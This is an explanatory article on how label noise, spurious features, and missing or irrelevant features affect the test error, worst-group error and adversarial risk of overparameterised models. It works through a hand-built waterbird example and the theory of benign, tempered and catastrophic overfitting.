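# How noisy training data and spurious features affect the robustness of overparameterised models

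## Models, noise and features: the basic terms

An overparameterised machine-learning model has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit every training example exactly. Most large neural networks are overparameterised. Such a model can reproduce all of its training labels, including wrong ones, and statisticians call this exact fit interpolation. Label noise refers to training labels that differ from the correct ones, whether through random flips, human error or, where the labels are numbers, added noise. A feature is any part of the input that a model can use.

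Engineers now routinely train models that interpolate their data, and these models often predict well. Older textbooks advise against interpolation on the ground that a model that reproduces the noise in its data will predict badly on new data. Whether noise and misleading features harm an interpolating model depends as much on how harm is defined as on the kind of noise or feature. A classifier with excellent average accuracy may still fail on most members of a small group, or on inputs that someone has altered slightly. Below, n is the number of training examples, p the number of parameters and y a label.

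### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) raised the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, published at a conference in 2017. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, and nothing added to discourage overfitting, the same network again reached 100% in training but classified 86% of test images correctly. As the share of random labels increased, test error rose steadily while training error stayed at zero. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

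Classical theory attributes good prediction to limited capacity. If a family of models is too small to fit arbitrary labels, a low training error is evidence of a low test error. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit arbitrary labels, so limited capacity does not explain why they predicted well when trained on the true labels. This gap in the theory remains nearly a decade later. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) observe in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that most proposed explanations appeal to a preference for "simple" exact fits. This kind of simplicity is a property of a single model rather than a family, and they know of no theorem that connects it to good prediction.

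### An exact fit worked by hand

A linear model with three parameters is enough to show where the freedom lies. Suppose it has to tell waterbirds (y = +1) from landbirds (y = −1) using three measurements of a photograph:

- x₁ is +1 if the bird has webbed feet and −1 if not.
- x₂ is +1 if the background is water, −1 if it is forest and 0 if it is open sky.
- x₃ is 1 if the camera printed a date stamp on the picture and 0 otherwise.

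The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and the sign of the output gives the class. Both training photographs show ducks. The first has a duck on a lake and no stamp, so x = (1, 1, 0), and is correctly labelled +1. The second has a duck against the sky and a stamp, so x = (1, 0, 1), and is mislabelled −1.

An exact fit must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₃ = −1. Two equations in three unknowns leave one free number t, and every w = (t, 1 − t, −1 − t) fits both labels perfectly. With t = 1 the weights are (1, 0, −2), so the feet determine the class, and a large negative weight on the stamp makes the model fit the wrong label. This is memorisation, which means fitting a training example through details peculiar to it rather than through a pattern that holds for new data. With t = 0 the weights are (0, 1, −1), and the feet have no effect on the prediction. Training error is zero in both cases,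 so the data do not determine which weights to choose.

The training procedure determines which exact fit the model reaches. The squared length of w is 3t² + 2, which is smallest at t = 0, so (0, 1, −1) is the minimum-norm interpolator, the parameter vector with the smallest Euclidean length among those that fit the data exactly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the squared error, ends there if it starts from zero. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) explains that each step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start from zero remain a weighted sum of those inputs, and only one exact fit has that form. Here it is the lake photograph minus the sky photograph, (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1). *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that the common variant that uses one example at a time, with small steps,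 leads to the exact fit nearest the starting point. If it started from the correct rule, (1, 0, 0), it would end at (1/3, 2/3, −4/3).

If both labels had been right, the minimum-norm fit would have been (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which relies mostly on the feet. One wrong label reduces the weight on the feet from 2/3 to zero. The effect is exaggerated here because half of the labels are wrong. In a real dataset, many other ducks would increase the weight again.

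Much of the theory concerns this estimator, partly because gradient methods often converge to a minimum-norm solution of some kind, as *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes. A small norm does not guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that one way of preprocessing images of handwritten digits raised the norm of the exact fit from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

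Ridge regression, the usual alternative to an exact fit, minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of w. For the two ducks with one wrong label, the solution is (0, 1, −1)/(1 + λ), so at λ = 1 the outputs shrink from ±1 to ±1/2. With both labels correct, it is (2, 1, 1)/(3 + λ), and the outputs shrink only to 3/4. The penalty shrinks a pattern more when the two photographs conflict on it than when they agree, which is why ridge regression helps against noise. When one label is wrong, no value of λ restores the weight on the feet, because two ducks with opposite labels carry no information about feet. As λ goes to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator.

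In linear regression, p equals the number of measurements, so nobody can enlarge the model without changing the data. The random features model removes this tie. It is a two-layer network,

f(x) = a₁s(θ₁·x) + … + aₚs(θₚ·x),

where s is a fixed nonlinear function and the first-layer weights θ are random and never change. Ridge regression sets only the last-layer weights a. The three bird measurements could feed a model with p = 3 or p = 3 million. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, chose this model for that reason and derived its test error exactly for large n, p and input size. The random first layer also imitates the random starting weights of a real network, as *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) points out. A real network goes on to adjust its first layer, however, and the random features model cannot.

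### Kinds of label noise

In regression, theorists usually model label noise as a random number with variance σ² added to each y. Noise models for classification are more varied, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the standard ones for two classes. The mildest is uniform noise, in which every label flips with the same probability η < 1/2, whatever the photograph shows. A classifier with true error R then disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. This rate rises with R, so with enough data the classifier that disagrees least is also the best one. The argument fails for interpolating classifiers because they all agree with every training label, so disagreement can't be used to rank them.

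With K classes, uniform noise changes a label to each wrong class with probability η/(K − 1). Class-dependent noise has different rates for different true classes, as when annotators mistake landbirds for waterbirds more often than the reverse. Under input-dependent noise, the rate varies with the photograph. For example, a distant duck in fog is more likely to be mislabelled than a close one in sunlight. Theorists usually cap the rate at a constant below 1/2 for every input (Massart noise) or let it approach 1/2 on a small share of inputs (Tsybakov noise).

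Human error is mostly of the input-dependent kind. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, three workers to an image. Single workers were wrong on 17% to 18% of images, and a majority vote was wrong on 9%. Some 40% of images received at least one wrong label. Had the workers erred independently of one another and of the image, that figure would have been about 44%, so the mistakes pile up on the same pictures. They also fall between similar classes, with trucks and automobiles changing places far more often than most pairs. More recent work keeps this picture: *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes crowd errors as a range from random slips to images that are truly hard for people. (It files the hard images under "noisy not at random", a term that Diochnos reserves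 for adversarial corruption, so the label alone does not tell a reader which is meant.)

How much label noise a classifier can withstand depends on the kind of noise. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022) calculated that an ideal classifier for ten classes withstands uniform noise until 90% of labels are wrong, but class-dependent noise only until 50% if each class flips to one particular other class. Neither limit holds for input-dependent noise. The most damaging flips give examples far from any class boundary their most likely wrong label, and on synthetic data these markedly lowered a small network's accuracy at noise rates of 10% and 20%. The difference between input-dependent and class-dependent noise was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where an unprotected network scored 76.9% with the former and 78.2% with the latter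 at a 20% noise rate, perhaps because the experiment used visual similarity to approximate the distance to a class boundary.

In worst-case corruption, an adversary chooses the changes. If the adversary can change only labels, at a randomly selected fraction η of examples, learning is possible for any η below 1/2, given enough data and a limited family of rules that contains the correct one. If the adversary can also replace the photographs, much less corruption is enough to prevent accurate learning. Diochnos reproduces a proof by Kearns and Li that no method can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% for ε = 10%. For example, if a rare type of photograph makes up a share ε of the clean data, the adversary can insert copies of it with the wrong label until right and wrong labels are equally common for that type. No learner can then tell which label is right,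 and a wrong guess produces an error of ε.

Noisy training data and spurious features differ from poisoning, in which an attacker picks the training examples to corrupt, and from test-time attacks, which alter a trained model's inputs but not its training data.

### Core, spurious, irrelevant and missing features

The webbed feet in the bird example are a core feature, a part of the input that determines the correct label. The background is a spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives each example a label y and a second attribute a, here the background. The core part of the input depends on y and the spurious part on a, and in most training examples a and y match.

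The date stamp is an irrelevant feature, also called a fake or nuisance feature, which is a model input unrelated to the label. A missing feature affects the label but is left out of the model, such as whether the bird dives for its food, which a photograph of a perched bird cannot show. *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features* (Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén, 2022) puts both kinds into one linear model. The true y is a sum of contributions from included and missing features plus noise, while the fitted model contains the included features and some fake ones that are statistically independent of all the real ones. This independence holds over the whole population but not in every sample. Among the two ducks, the stamp coincides perfectly with the wrong label, and models use such coincidences to memorise labels.

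### Four measures of failure

Ordinary test error is the error rate on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Worst-group error is the error rate on the group of examples where the model does worst. Out-of-distribution error is the error rate on data from a different distribution.

The standard test case for the difference is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land (*SwordBench*, 2026). A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly, an error of 5%. On the official test set, which puts half of each kind of bird on each background, its error is 50%. Its worst-group error is 100%, since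 it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Real networks fall between this rule and the correct one. A standard network in the 2019 experiments had 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% accuracy on its worst group. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 52.3% for training on randomly selected data, which suggests that the problem persists.

Worst-group error is also an upper bound on the overall error after one type of shift. If the proportions of the four groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same, the new overall error is a weighted average of the four group errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

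Adversarial risk is the expected error when an attacker can move each input by up to a small fixed distance r to make the model fail. In a linear model, this changes the output by at most r times the length of the weight vector w, so models with long weight vectors are more vulnerable. The table gives all the measures for models fitted to the two duck photographs, assuming that new photographs have no date stamps and that 95% of them show the bird on its usual background. The attacker can move the three measurements by a total distance of up to r = 0.5.

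| Fit | Weights | Ordinary error | Error with backgrounds evenly split | Worst-group error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm, both labels correct | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Minimum-norm, one label wrong | (0, 1, −1) | 5% | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| Longer exact fit, one label wrong | (1, 0, −2) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both models interpolate the same data, including the wrong label. The minimum-norm model fails on birds in unusual places. The larger-norm model classifies those birds perfectly, but it fits the wrong label by putting a large weight on the stamp measurement. A faint trace of a stamp, together with a slight change to the feet, is therefore enough to make it classify any duck as a landbird.

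## Noisy labels and ordinary test error

The weights of an interpolating model contain every error in its training labels. In the two-duck example, one wrong label removed the feet from the prediction. A model with many more features can spread such errors so thinly that they hardly affect new predictions, but the minimum-norm rule also spreads the true pattern thinly. The ordinary test error depends on the balance between these two effects, and it can be calculated exactly for linear regression.

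### Lost signal and absorbed noise

Suppose each label is y = β·x + ε, where β is a vector of p true weights, the p features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and ε is noise with variance σ². The model is trained on n < p examples. The excess error of a fitted weight vector w is its expected squared error on new examples minus σ², which no model can avoid. With these features, the excess error equals the squared distance between w and β.

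The minimum-norm fit is a weighted sum of the training inputs, as in the duck example. Those n inputs span only n of the p dimensions, so the fit misses the part of β that is perpendicular to all of them. Because the inputs point in random directions, their span contains on average a share n/p of the squared length of β, and the fit misses the remaining 1 − n/p.

Noise adds an error inside the span. To fit the noise in one label without changing the other n − 1 predictions, the weights must move along the part of that example's input that is perpendicular to the other inputs. If this part has squared length L, changing the prediction by ε takes a step of squared length ε²/L. The other inputs occupy n − 1 of the p dimensions, leaving p − n + 1, so L is a sum of p − n + 1 squared Gaussian variables, and the average of 1/L is 1/(p − n − 1). Each label therefore contributes σ²/(p − n − 1) to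 the error. Because the noise in different labels is independent, the n contributions add up to nσ²/(p − n − 1).

The lost signal lies outside the span and the absorbed noise inside it, so their squared lengths add too:

excess error = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1), for p ≥ n + 2.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved a slightly more general version, which holds exactly for any finite n and p. With n = 100, σ² = 1 and a total signal ‖β‖² of 10, it gives these values:

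| Parameters p | Noise term | Share of signal lost | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100 | 2% | 100.2 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% | 12.0 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 9.9 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 10. The fit with 110 parameters has a higher excess error, although it retains 91% of the signal. The fit with 10,000 parameters is hardly better than always predicting zero, although noise adds almost nothing to its error.

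### The error peak and the second descent

The noise term grows sharply near p = n because the perpendicular part of each input is then very short. At p = n this part has only one dimension left, so L is often close to zero and the weights must change a lot to fit a small error. Below p = n the model cannot fit all the labels, and ordinary least squares has a noise error of σ²p/(n − p − 1). For n = 100 and σ² = 1, this is 1.02 at p = 50 and 10 at p = 90. The error therefore rises as p approaches n from either side, and its expected value is infinite from p = n − 1 to p = n + 1.

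In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Work on neural networks made the term popular, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the curve to about three decades earlier and points out that linear models and random forests also produce it.

In the table, β changes with p because the same total signal is spread over more features. In practice, people who enlarge a model usually keep the task fixed and give the model more of the relevant information. Belkin and colleagues modelled this by assuming that D features affect the label and that the model uses p of them, chosen at random. The omitted features act as additional noise. For D = 100, n = 40, a total signal of 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives an expected squared error on new data, including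 unavoidable noise, of 1.04 with no features, 25.4 with 42, 3.0 with 50 and 0.67 with all 100. The model with all D features has lower expected error than every model with p ≤ n whenever the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖β‖²/σ², exceeds D/(D − n − 1). Here the ratio is 25 and the threshold is about 1.7.

This advantage depends on not knowing which features matter most. If someone can rank them by importance in advance and add the best ones first, the lowest error occurs at some p ≤ n, in line with classical statistics. The peak also depends on the absence of regularisation. Belkin and colleagues cite a result by Hastie and colleagues that ridge regression with the best choice of λ has no double descent.

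The second descent also does not make overfitting benign. When features have equal variance, adding more of them removes the signal from test predictions along with the noise. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with 5,000 examples and a signal confined to 500 features. As the number of features grew, the test error of the minimum-norm fit approached that of predicting zero.

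They also calculated the error of an ideal interpolator, which may use β itself to choose among the exact fits. For Gaussian features, this error averages to the same σ²n/(p − n − 1), so no rule for choosing an exact fit can do better on average. If p stays at twice n, this error remains about σ² however large n becomes. Harmless interpolation requires p to grow faster than n, along with some way to keep the signal.

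### Strong directions for the signal, weak ones for the noise

The signal can survive if the features have unequal variances. Suppose there are n = 100 training examples, and the inputs vary along 5 strong directions with variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones with variance 0.0005. A direction is a combination of features, chosen so that different directions are uncorrelated. The weak directions have a total variance of 5, so the weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 5. Because there are so many weak directions, the weak parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The model can therefore use them to change its prediction on any one training example to match the label, with little effect on its predictions for the others.

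However, a large correction needs large weights, and the minimum-norm rule keeps weights small. For the strong directions, the fit is nearly the same as ridge regression with λ = 5. Their weights are multiplied by about 100/(100 + 5), so the fit loses only 0.2% of a signal that lies in them. The noise adds about 0.045σ² to the test error through the strong directions and 0.01σ² through the weak ones. If all 10,005 directions had variance 1, the noise would add 0.01σ², but the fit would lose 99% of the signal.

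Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this picture into a general condition. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the directions, from strongest to weakest. Two effective ranks count the directions after the kth:

rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)/vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)²/(vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

If N directions of equal variance remain, both ranks equal N. If each variance is half the one before it, rₖ is at most 2 and Rₖ at most 3, no matter how many directions there are.

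The number of strong directions, k, is the smallest one for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. Beyond this point the weak directions together affect the training examples almost evenly, much as a ridge penalty does. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the noise then adds an expected error of σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ), up to constant factors. If k is not small compared with n, the noise costs at least a constant multiple of σ². Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

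- r₀/n, the total variance relative to the strongest direction and to n. A small value prevents the weak directions from shrinking the signal.
- k/n, the number of strong directions per example. The fit estimates each strong weight from noisy labels, as in ordinary regression, at a cost of about σ²/n.
- n/Rₖ, which is small only if the weak directions far outnumber the examples and no small group of them dominates.

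In the example, the three ratios are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and the last two add up to about the noise's contribution to test error calculated above. With equal variances, r₀ and R₀ both equal p, so the conditions can't both hold because p would have to be both much smaller and much larger than n.

Benign overfitting is rare when the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. The variances must decay almost exactly like 1/i, with just enough extra decay for their sum to be finite. A variance of 1/(i log²(i + 1)) for the ith direction meets this condition, but 1/i^1.1 decays too fast. The conditions are broader when the number of dimensions is finite but very large. Even if the variances of the original directions fall exponentially, adding a small, equal variance in every direction is enough, provided that the dimension grows faster than n and the total added variance is small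 compared with n but not exponentially small. The weak directions need not carry any information about the label, so irrelevant features, even ones added on purpose, can make overfitting benign.

These results concern average error on new inputs, not adversarial risk, and assume that variation along different directions is independent. Bartlett and colleagues noted that this assumption fails for very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear models. The condition has nevertheless held up for the minimum-norm fit, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the same criteria for the Euclidean norm as a special case of a broader theory.

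### How signal leaks and noise concentrates

Muthukumar and colleagues explain the same trade-off using features that are waves of increasing frequency. If the label is measured at n evenly spaced points, some fast waves take the same values as a slow wave at every point and differ from it only in between. Signal engineers call such waves aliases. With n = 100 points and p = 1,000 waves, every wave belongs to a group of ten that have identical values at all 100 points.

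If the true function is one of these waves, the minimum-norm fit gives each member of its group a tenth of the correct weight, because ten weights of 1/10 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1. Muthukumar and colleagues call this leakage of weight "signal bleed", and they call the errors that the nine false waves add between the measured points "contamination".

The noise is spread evenly over the 100 groups and is also split among the ten waves in each group. This split reduces its squared length to a tenth, for a total of 0.1σ², which is close to the 0.11 in the table.

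Giving the slow waves larger variances preserves the signal. If the true wave has variance 1 and its nine aliases have a total variance of 0.1, the true wave keeps 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, of its weight. But the noise in that group is preserved too. A good fit therefore favours the true wave in only a few groups, which is the requirement that k/n be small, and lets the weight spread over the aliases in the other groups, which contain only noise. This preference must be set before the data arrive, because the minimum-norm rule provides no way to determine from the labels which wave to favour.

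Methods that look for a few important features avoid the leak but handle noise badly. The usual example is basis pursuit, which chooses the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This fit tends to use few features, so it can find a signal that depends on only a few. When Muthukumar and colleagues used such methods to fit labels that were pure noise, the fits also concentrated the noise in few features, and adding more features reduced the error only slightly. Concentration matters because a weight of 1 on one feature has a squared length of 1, whereas the same total weight spread evenly over 100 features has a squared length of 1/100.

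One two-stage method first recovers the signal with a sparse fit, then spreads the leftover noise over many features. When the signal is sparse, the combined model fits the training data exactly and has a test error of the smallest possible order. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* studies basis pursuit, the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. It shows that whether overfitting is benign for this method can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian features.

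### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Most exact fits are neither harmless nor useless. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as n grows, when the training labels contain noise:

| Overfitting | Limit in regression | Limit in classification with K equally common classes | Example |
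|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible error | The lowest possible error | Averaging nearby labels with weights that become infinite at the training points |
| Tempered | Higher, but finite | Higher, but better than guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the error of guessing | Linear regression with p = n (infinite error) |

The nearest-example rule shows why tempered overfitting is common. If a share η of the labels is wrong, a new input's nearest neighbour has a wrong label with probability η. More data brings the neighbour closer but doesn't make its label more reliable.

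Mallinar and colleagues studied kernel regression to find out what separates the three cases. Kernel regression is linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features that a chosen function, the kernel, derives from the input. As in the condition of Bartlett and colleagues, the outcome depends on how fast the variances of the directions decay. If the ith variance is i^−a for some a > 1, and there is no ridge penalty, the excess error approaches (a − 1)σ². The effective ranks roughly explain why. For this decay, rₖ is about k/(a − 1), so it reaches bn only when k is about (a − 1)bn. The number of strong directions, k, therefore grows in proportion to n, and k/n never falls to zero.

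Much faster eigenvalue decay, such as i^(−log i), makes the fit catastrophic, while any fixed positive ridge penalty makes the fit benign. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic without a penalty. The kernel for an infinitely wide ReLU network has power-law decay, so its fit is tempered, but its excess error is of order σ²/d for inputs of dimension d, which is small in high dimensions. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics and is not a complete proof, though it closely matched simulations by Mallinar and colleagues.

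They also trained image classifiers to fit noisy labels exactly. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), a large network's error increased with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In several such experiments, the error eventually rose by about one percentage point for each additional point of label noise, the same slope as for the nearest-example rule. Networks whose training stopped before they fitted the noise came close to benign behaviour. Even a small network trained only to learn a constant label did not learn it perfectly when it fitted a few flipped labels.

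All these datasets were of moderate size. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) still cited the conclusion as the typical behaviour of networks that interpolate noisy data.

### The contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Real datasets naturally contain some label noise, and its effect differs between them. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and a larger one on ImageNet for 500 passes instead of the usual 90. The CIFAR-10 network fitted its training data without performing worse on held-out images. On ImageNet, the held-out loss began to rise partway through training, while the training loss kept falling.

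Wen and colleagues call overfitting benign if performance does not drop as a model fits more of its training data. This test is more lenient than the limit Mallinar and colleagues use, because it compares a model with its own earlier state rather than with the best possible model. This explains why the two groups could reach different verdicts on CIFAR-10. The version Mallinar and colleagues used also had flipped labels, while Wen and colleagues began with the original labels.

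Two differences between the datasets could account for the contrast. ImageNet is known to contain mislabelled images and images that fit several labels. It also has over a million training images, so a network with about ten million parameters has about ten parameters per image, compared with about 200 on CIFAR-10. Wen and colleagues call a model mildly overparameterised if the number of parameters per training example stays constant as the dataset grows, and heavily overparameterised if that number increases.

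Wen and colleagues analysed a linear classifier on two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, whose centres are far apart relative to their spread. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss leads to the exact fit with the widest margin between the classes. Under mild overparameterisation, the error of this classifier goes to zero with more data if all labels are correct. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the error stays above a positive constant for every sample size n, although gradient descent passes through a good classifier before it reaches the exact fit. Earlier work had proved that heavily overparameterised classifiers overfit benignly even with wrong labels, so Wen and colleagues describe a phase change between mild and heavy overparameterisation.

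For small η, this constant is roughly (η/r)·exp(−r/η), where r = p/n and unspecified numerical factors are omitted. With r = 10, η = 0.1 and those factors set to 1, it is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The theorem therefore shows that some harm persists, but not that the harm is large enough to matter on ImageNet. In the paper's simulations, noisy labels caused overfitting even at sizes where the theory for heavy overparameterisation predicts none in the limit.

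Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are better evidence for the explanation. When they randomised some of the labels, accuracy on held-out images rose at first and then fell steeply. They also trained versions of one network that differed only in width, with 20% label noise. All of them reached about the same best accuracy during training, but the wider networks had higher final accuracy. Label noise and the number of parameters per example therefore both affect how much accuracy is lost, as the theory predicts, though neither experiment shows how much each contributes on ImageNet.

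### More data in a fixed number of dimensions

Proofs of benign overfitting usually let the input dimension grow faster than the number of training examples, n. But the input dimension of CIFAR-10 is fixed at 3,072, and its training set has 50,000 images. Widening the network adds parameters but doesn't change the input dimension.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that smooth exact fits cannot overfit benignly in this situation. They measure smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order s, using integrals of qth powers. With high probability over the training data, every exact fit whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible has an excess error above a positive constant, no matter how many training examples there are.

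The proof compares the smoothest possible fit with the space around each noisy label:

1. A sum of small bumps, one at each training point and as high as its label, is an exact fit. Its norm is therefore an upper limit on the smallest possible norm.
2. A constant share of the training points have substantially wrong labels and lie at a distance of at least about n^(−1/d) from any other point, where d is the input dimension.
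3. A function within the norm limit cannot change fast enough to return to the correct value immediately. Around most of these points, it stays wrong throughout a ball whose radius is proportional to n^(−1/d).
4. Each ball fills a share of the input space proportional to 1/n, and the number of balls is proportional to n. The total share stays constant.

With more data, each region of error therefore shrinks, and the number of regions grows at the same rate. Earlier proofs for kernel methods covered only q = 2, while this one holds for any q ≥ 1 and for most common regression losses.

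The theorem requires s to lie between d/q and 1.5d/q, which allows only six or seven derivatives when d = 10 and q = 2. The guaranteed harm also shrinks quickly if the fit is slightly less smooth than it could be. With six derivatives, allowing fits with up to twice the smallest norm makes the lower bound about 1,000 times smaller. The theorem also applies only to smooth fits, not to every fit that interpolates the data. Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues in which a kernel method with a suitably chosen width interpolates noisy data in fixed dimension and still approaches the best possible error. Such a fit follows the true function almost everywhere and jumps to the wrong labels in very narrow spikes.

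Training does not necessarily produce the smoothest fit, so Madhow and Wang asked how well a network would predict if training favoured no particular fit. They analysed a large ReLU network whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data to a small tolerance. Nobody can carry out this draw in practice, but it isolates what the architecture contributes. If some small network represents the true rule, the random large network usually predicts well, because a small network fits inside a large one in very many ways. Negative biases can switch off the surplus units, whose outgoing weights can then take any value within the limits. With enough training data, settings that follow the true rule therefore occupy far more volume than settings that fit the data by accident.

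A small network that follows the true rule cannot fit data with wrong labels. The proof therefore adds units that produce a narrow spike at each mislabelled input, and the guarantee weakens as the number of spikes grows. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the share of new inputs on which the random network misses the true value is at most about η times the network's width, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the small network.

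Madhow and Wang describe this as tempered-type overfitting. The guarantee is informative only for small η, since at a width of 100 it allows errors on every input when 1% of the labels are wrong. It holds for a suitably chosen n rather than in the limit, and it slowly weakens as n grows further. Because it is an upper bound, the random network might do much better, even where the theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues rules out benign overfitting for the smoothest fit.

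## Missing and irrelevant features

People who build a model rarely know which features affect the label, so they leave out some relevant features and include some irrelevant ones. In linear regression with independent features, the effect of each mistake can be calculated exactly. A missing feature adds to the label noise. Adding irrelevant features shrinks the weights on the relevant ones, which hurts a stable model but can help an unstable one.

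### A missing feature as label noise

Suppose y = β_S·x_S + β_M·x_M + ε, but the model receives only x_S. As in the earlier formulas, the features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and ε has variance σ². To someone who cannot see x_M, its contribution β_M·x_M is a random number with mean zero and variance ‖β_M‖², unrelated to anything in the model. The model therefore behaves as if nothing were missing and the labels had the larger noise variance

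τ² = σ² + ‖β_M‖².

*Dimension Independent Generalization Error by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chen, Liu and Tong, 2021) considers models that keep only p of infinitely many features. It shows that if the features have unequal variances, each missing feature adds its variance times its squared weight to the error.

A second annotator can help average out random labelling mistakes, but not this noise, because x_M stays the same however often people label the example. Only measuring the missing feature removes its noise. The equivalence also requires the missing feature to be independent of the included ones. If it is correlated with an included feature, that feature's weight absorbs part of its effect, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

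Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) derived the same equivalence for classification in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*. In their model, the probability of the label +1 depends on β·z, where z contains all the relevant features and β has length 1. If the coefficients on the included features make up a share γ of the squared length of β, the rest of β·z acts as Gaussian noise with variance 1 − γ.

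Montanari and colleagues simulated 800 equally important features with 400 training examples. The labels were slightly random, so even the best possible classifier using all 800 features would disagree with about 7% of them. With only 400 of the features, the best possible classifier would disagree with about 26%. They trained the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Once the model had enough features to separate the training data, its test error fell as the number of features rose to 800, because each new feature removed some noise. Beyond 800, every new feature was irrelevant, and the error rose. The margin widened throughout, so it could not be used to detect the rise in error.

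### The cost of irrelevant features

Hellkvist and colleagues combined missing and irrelevant features in one formula. Their model includes p_S true features and p_F irrelevant ones, so p = p_S + p_F. The true weights on the irrelevant features are zero, but the model still has to estimate them. Training uses ordinary least squares when p < n and the minimum-norm interpolator when p > n.

The formula gives the parameter error, which is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights of all the features that affect the label. The model implicitly sets the weights of missing features to zero. For n > p + 1,

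parameter error = τ²p_S/(n − p − 1) + ‖β_M‖²,

and for p > n + 1,

parameter error = τ²np_S/(p(p − n − 1)) + ‖β_S‖²[1 − n/p − p_F·n(p − n)/((p − 1)p(p + 2))] + ‖β_M‖².

The terms have these meanings:

- The term with τ² is the noise that ends up in the true weights. The total noise in all p weights follows the earlier formulas, with τ² in place of σ². It is spread evenly on average, so the true features receive a share p_S/p.
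- The term with ‖β_S‖² is lost signal, which appears only above p = n. The minimum-norm fit misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal and also leaks some weight onto the irrelevant features. The last fraction in the brackets subtracts this leaked weight, because it is an error in the irrelevant weights and not in the true ones.
- The term ‖β_M‖² is the cost of ignoring the missing features. It is the only part of the parameter error that remains as n grows without limit. Missing features therefore count twice, here and inside τ².

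### Two worked cases

The table uses n = 100, σ² = 0.1, a total signal ‖β_S‖² of 1 and no missing features. It splits the parameter error into its two parts. The last column gives the excess prediction error, which is the same quantity as the excess error in the earlier formulas.

| True features p_S | Irrelevant features p_F | Noise in true weights | Lost signal | Parameter error | Excess prediction error |
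|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
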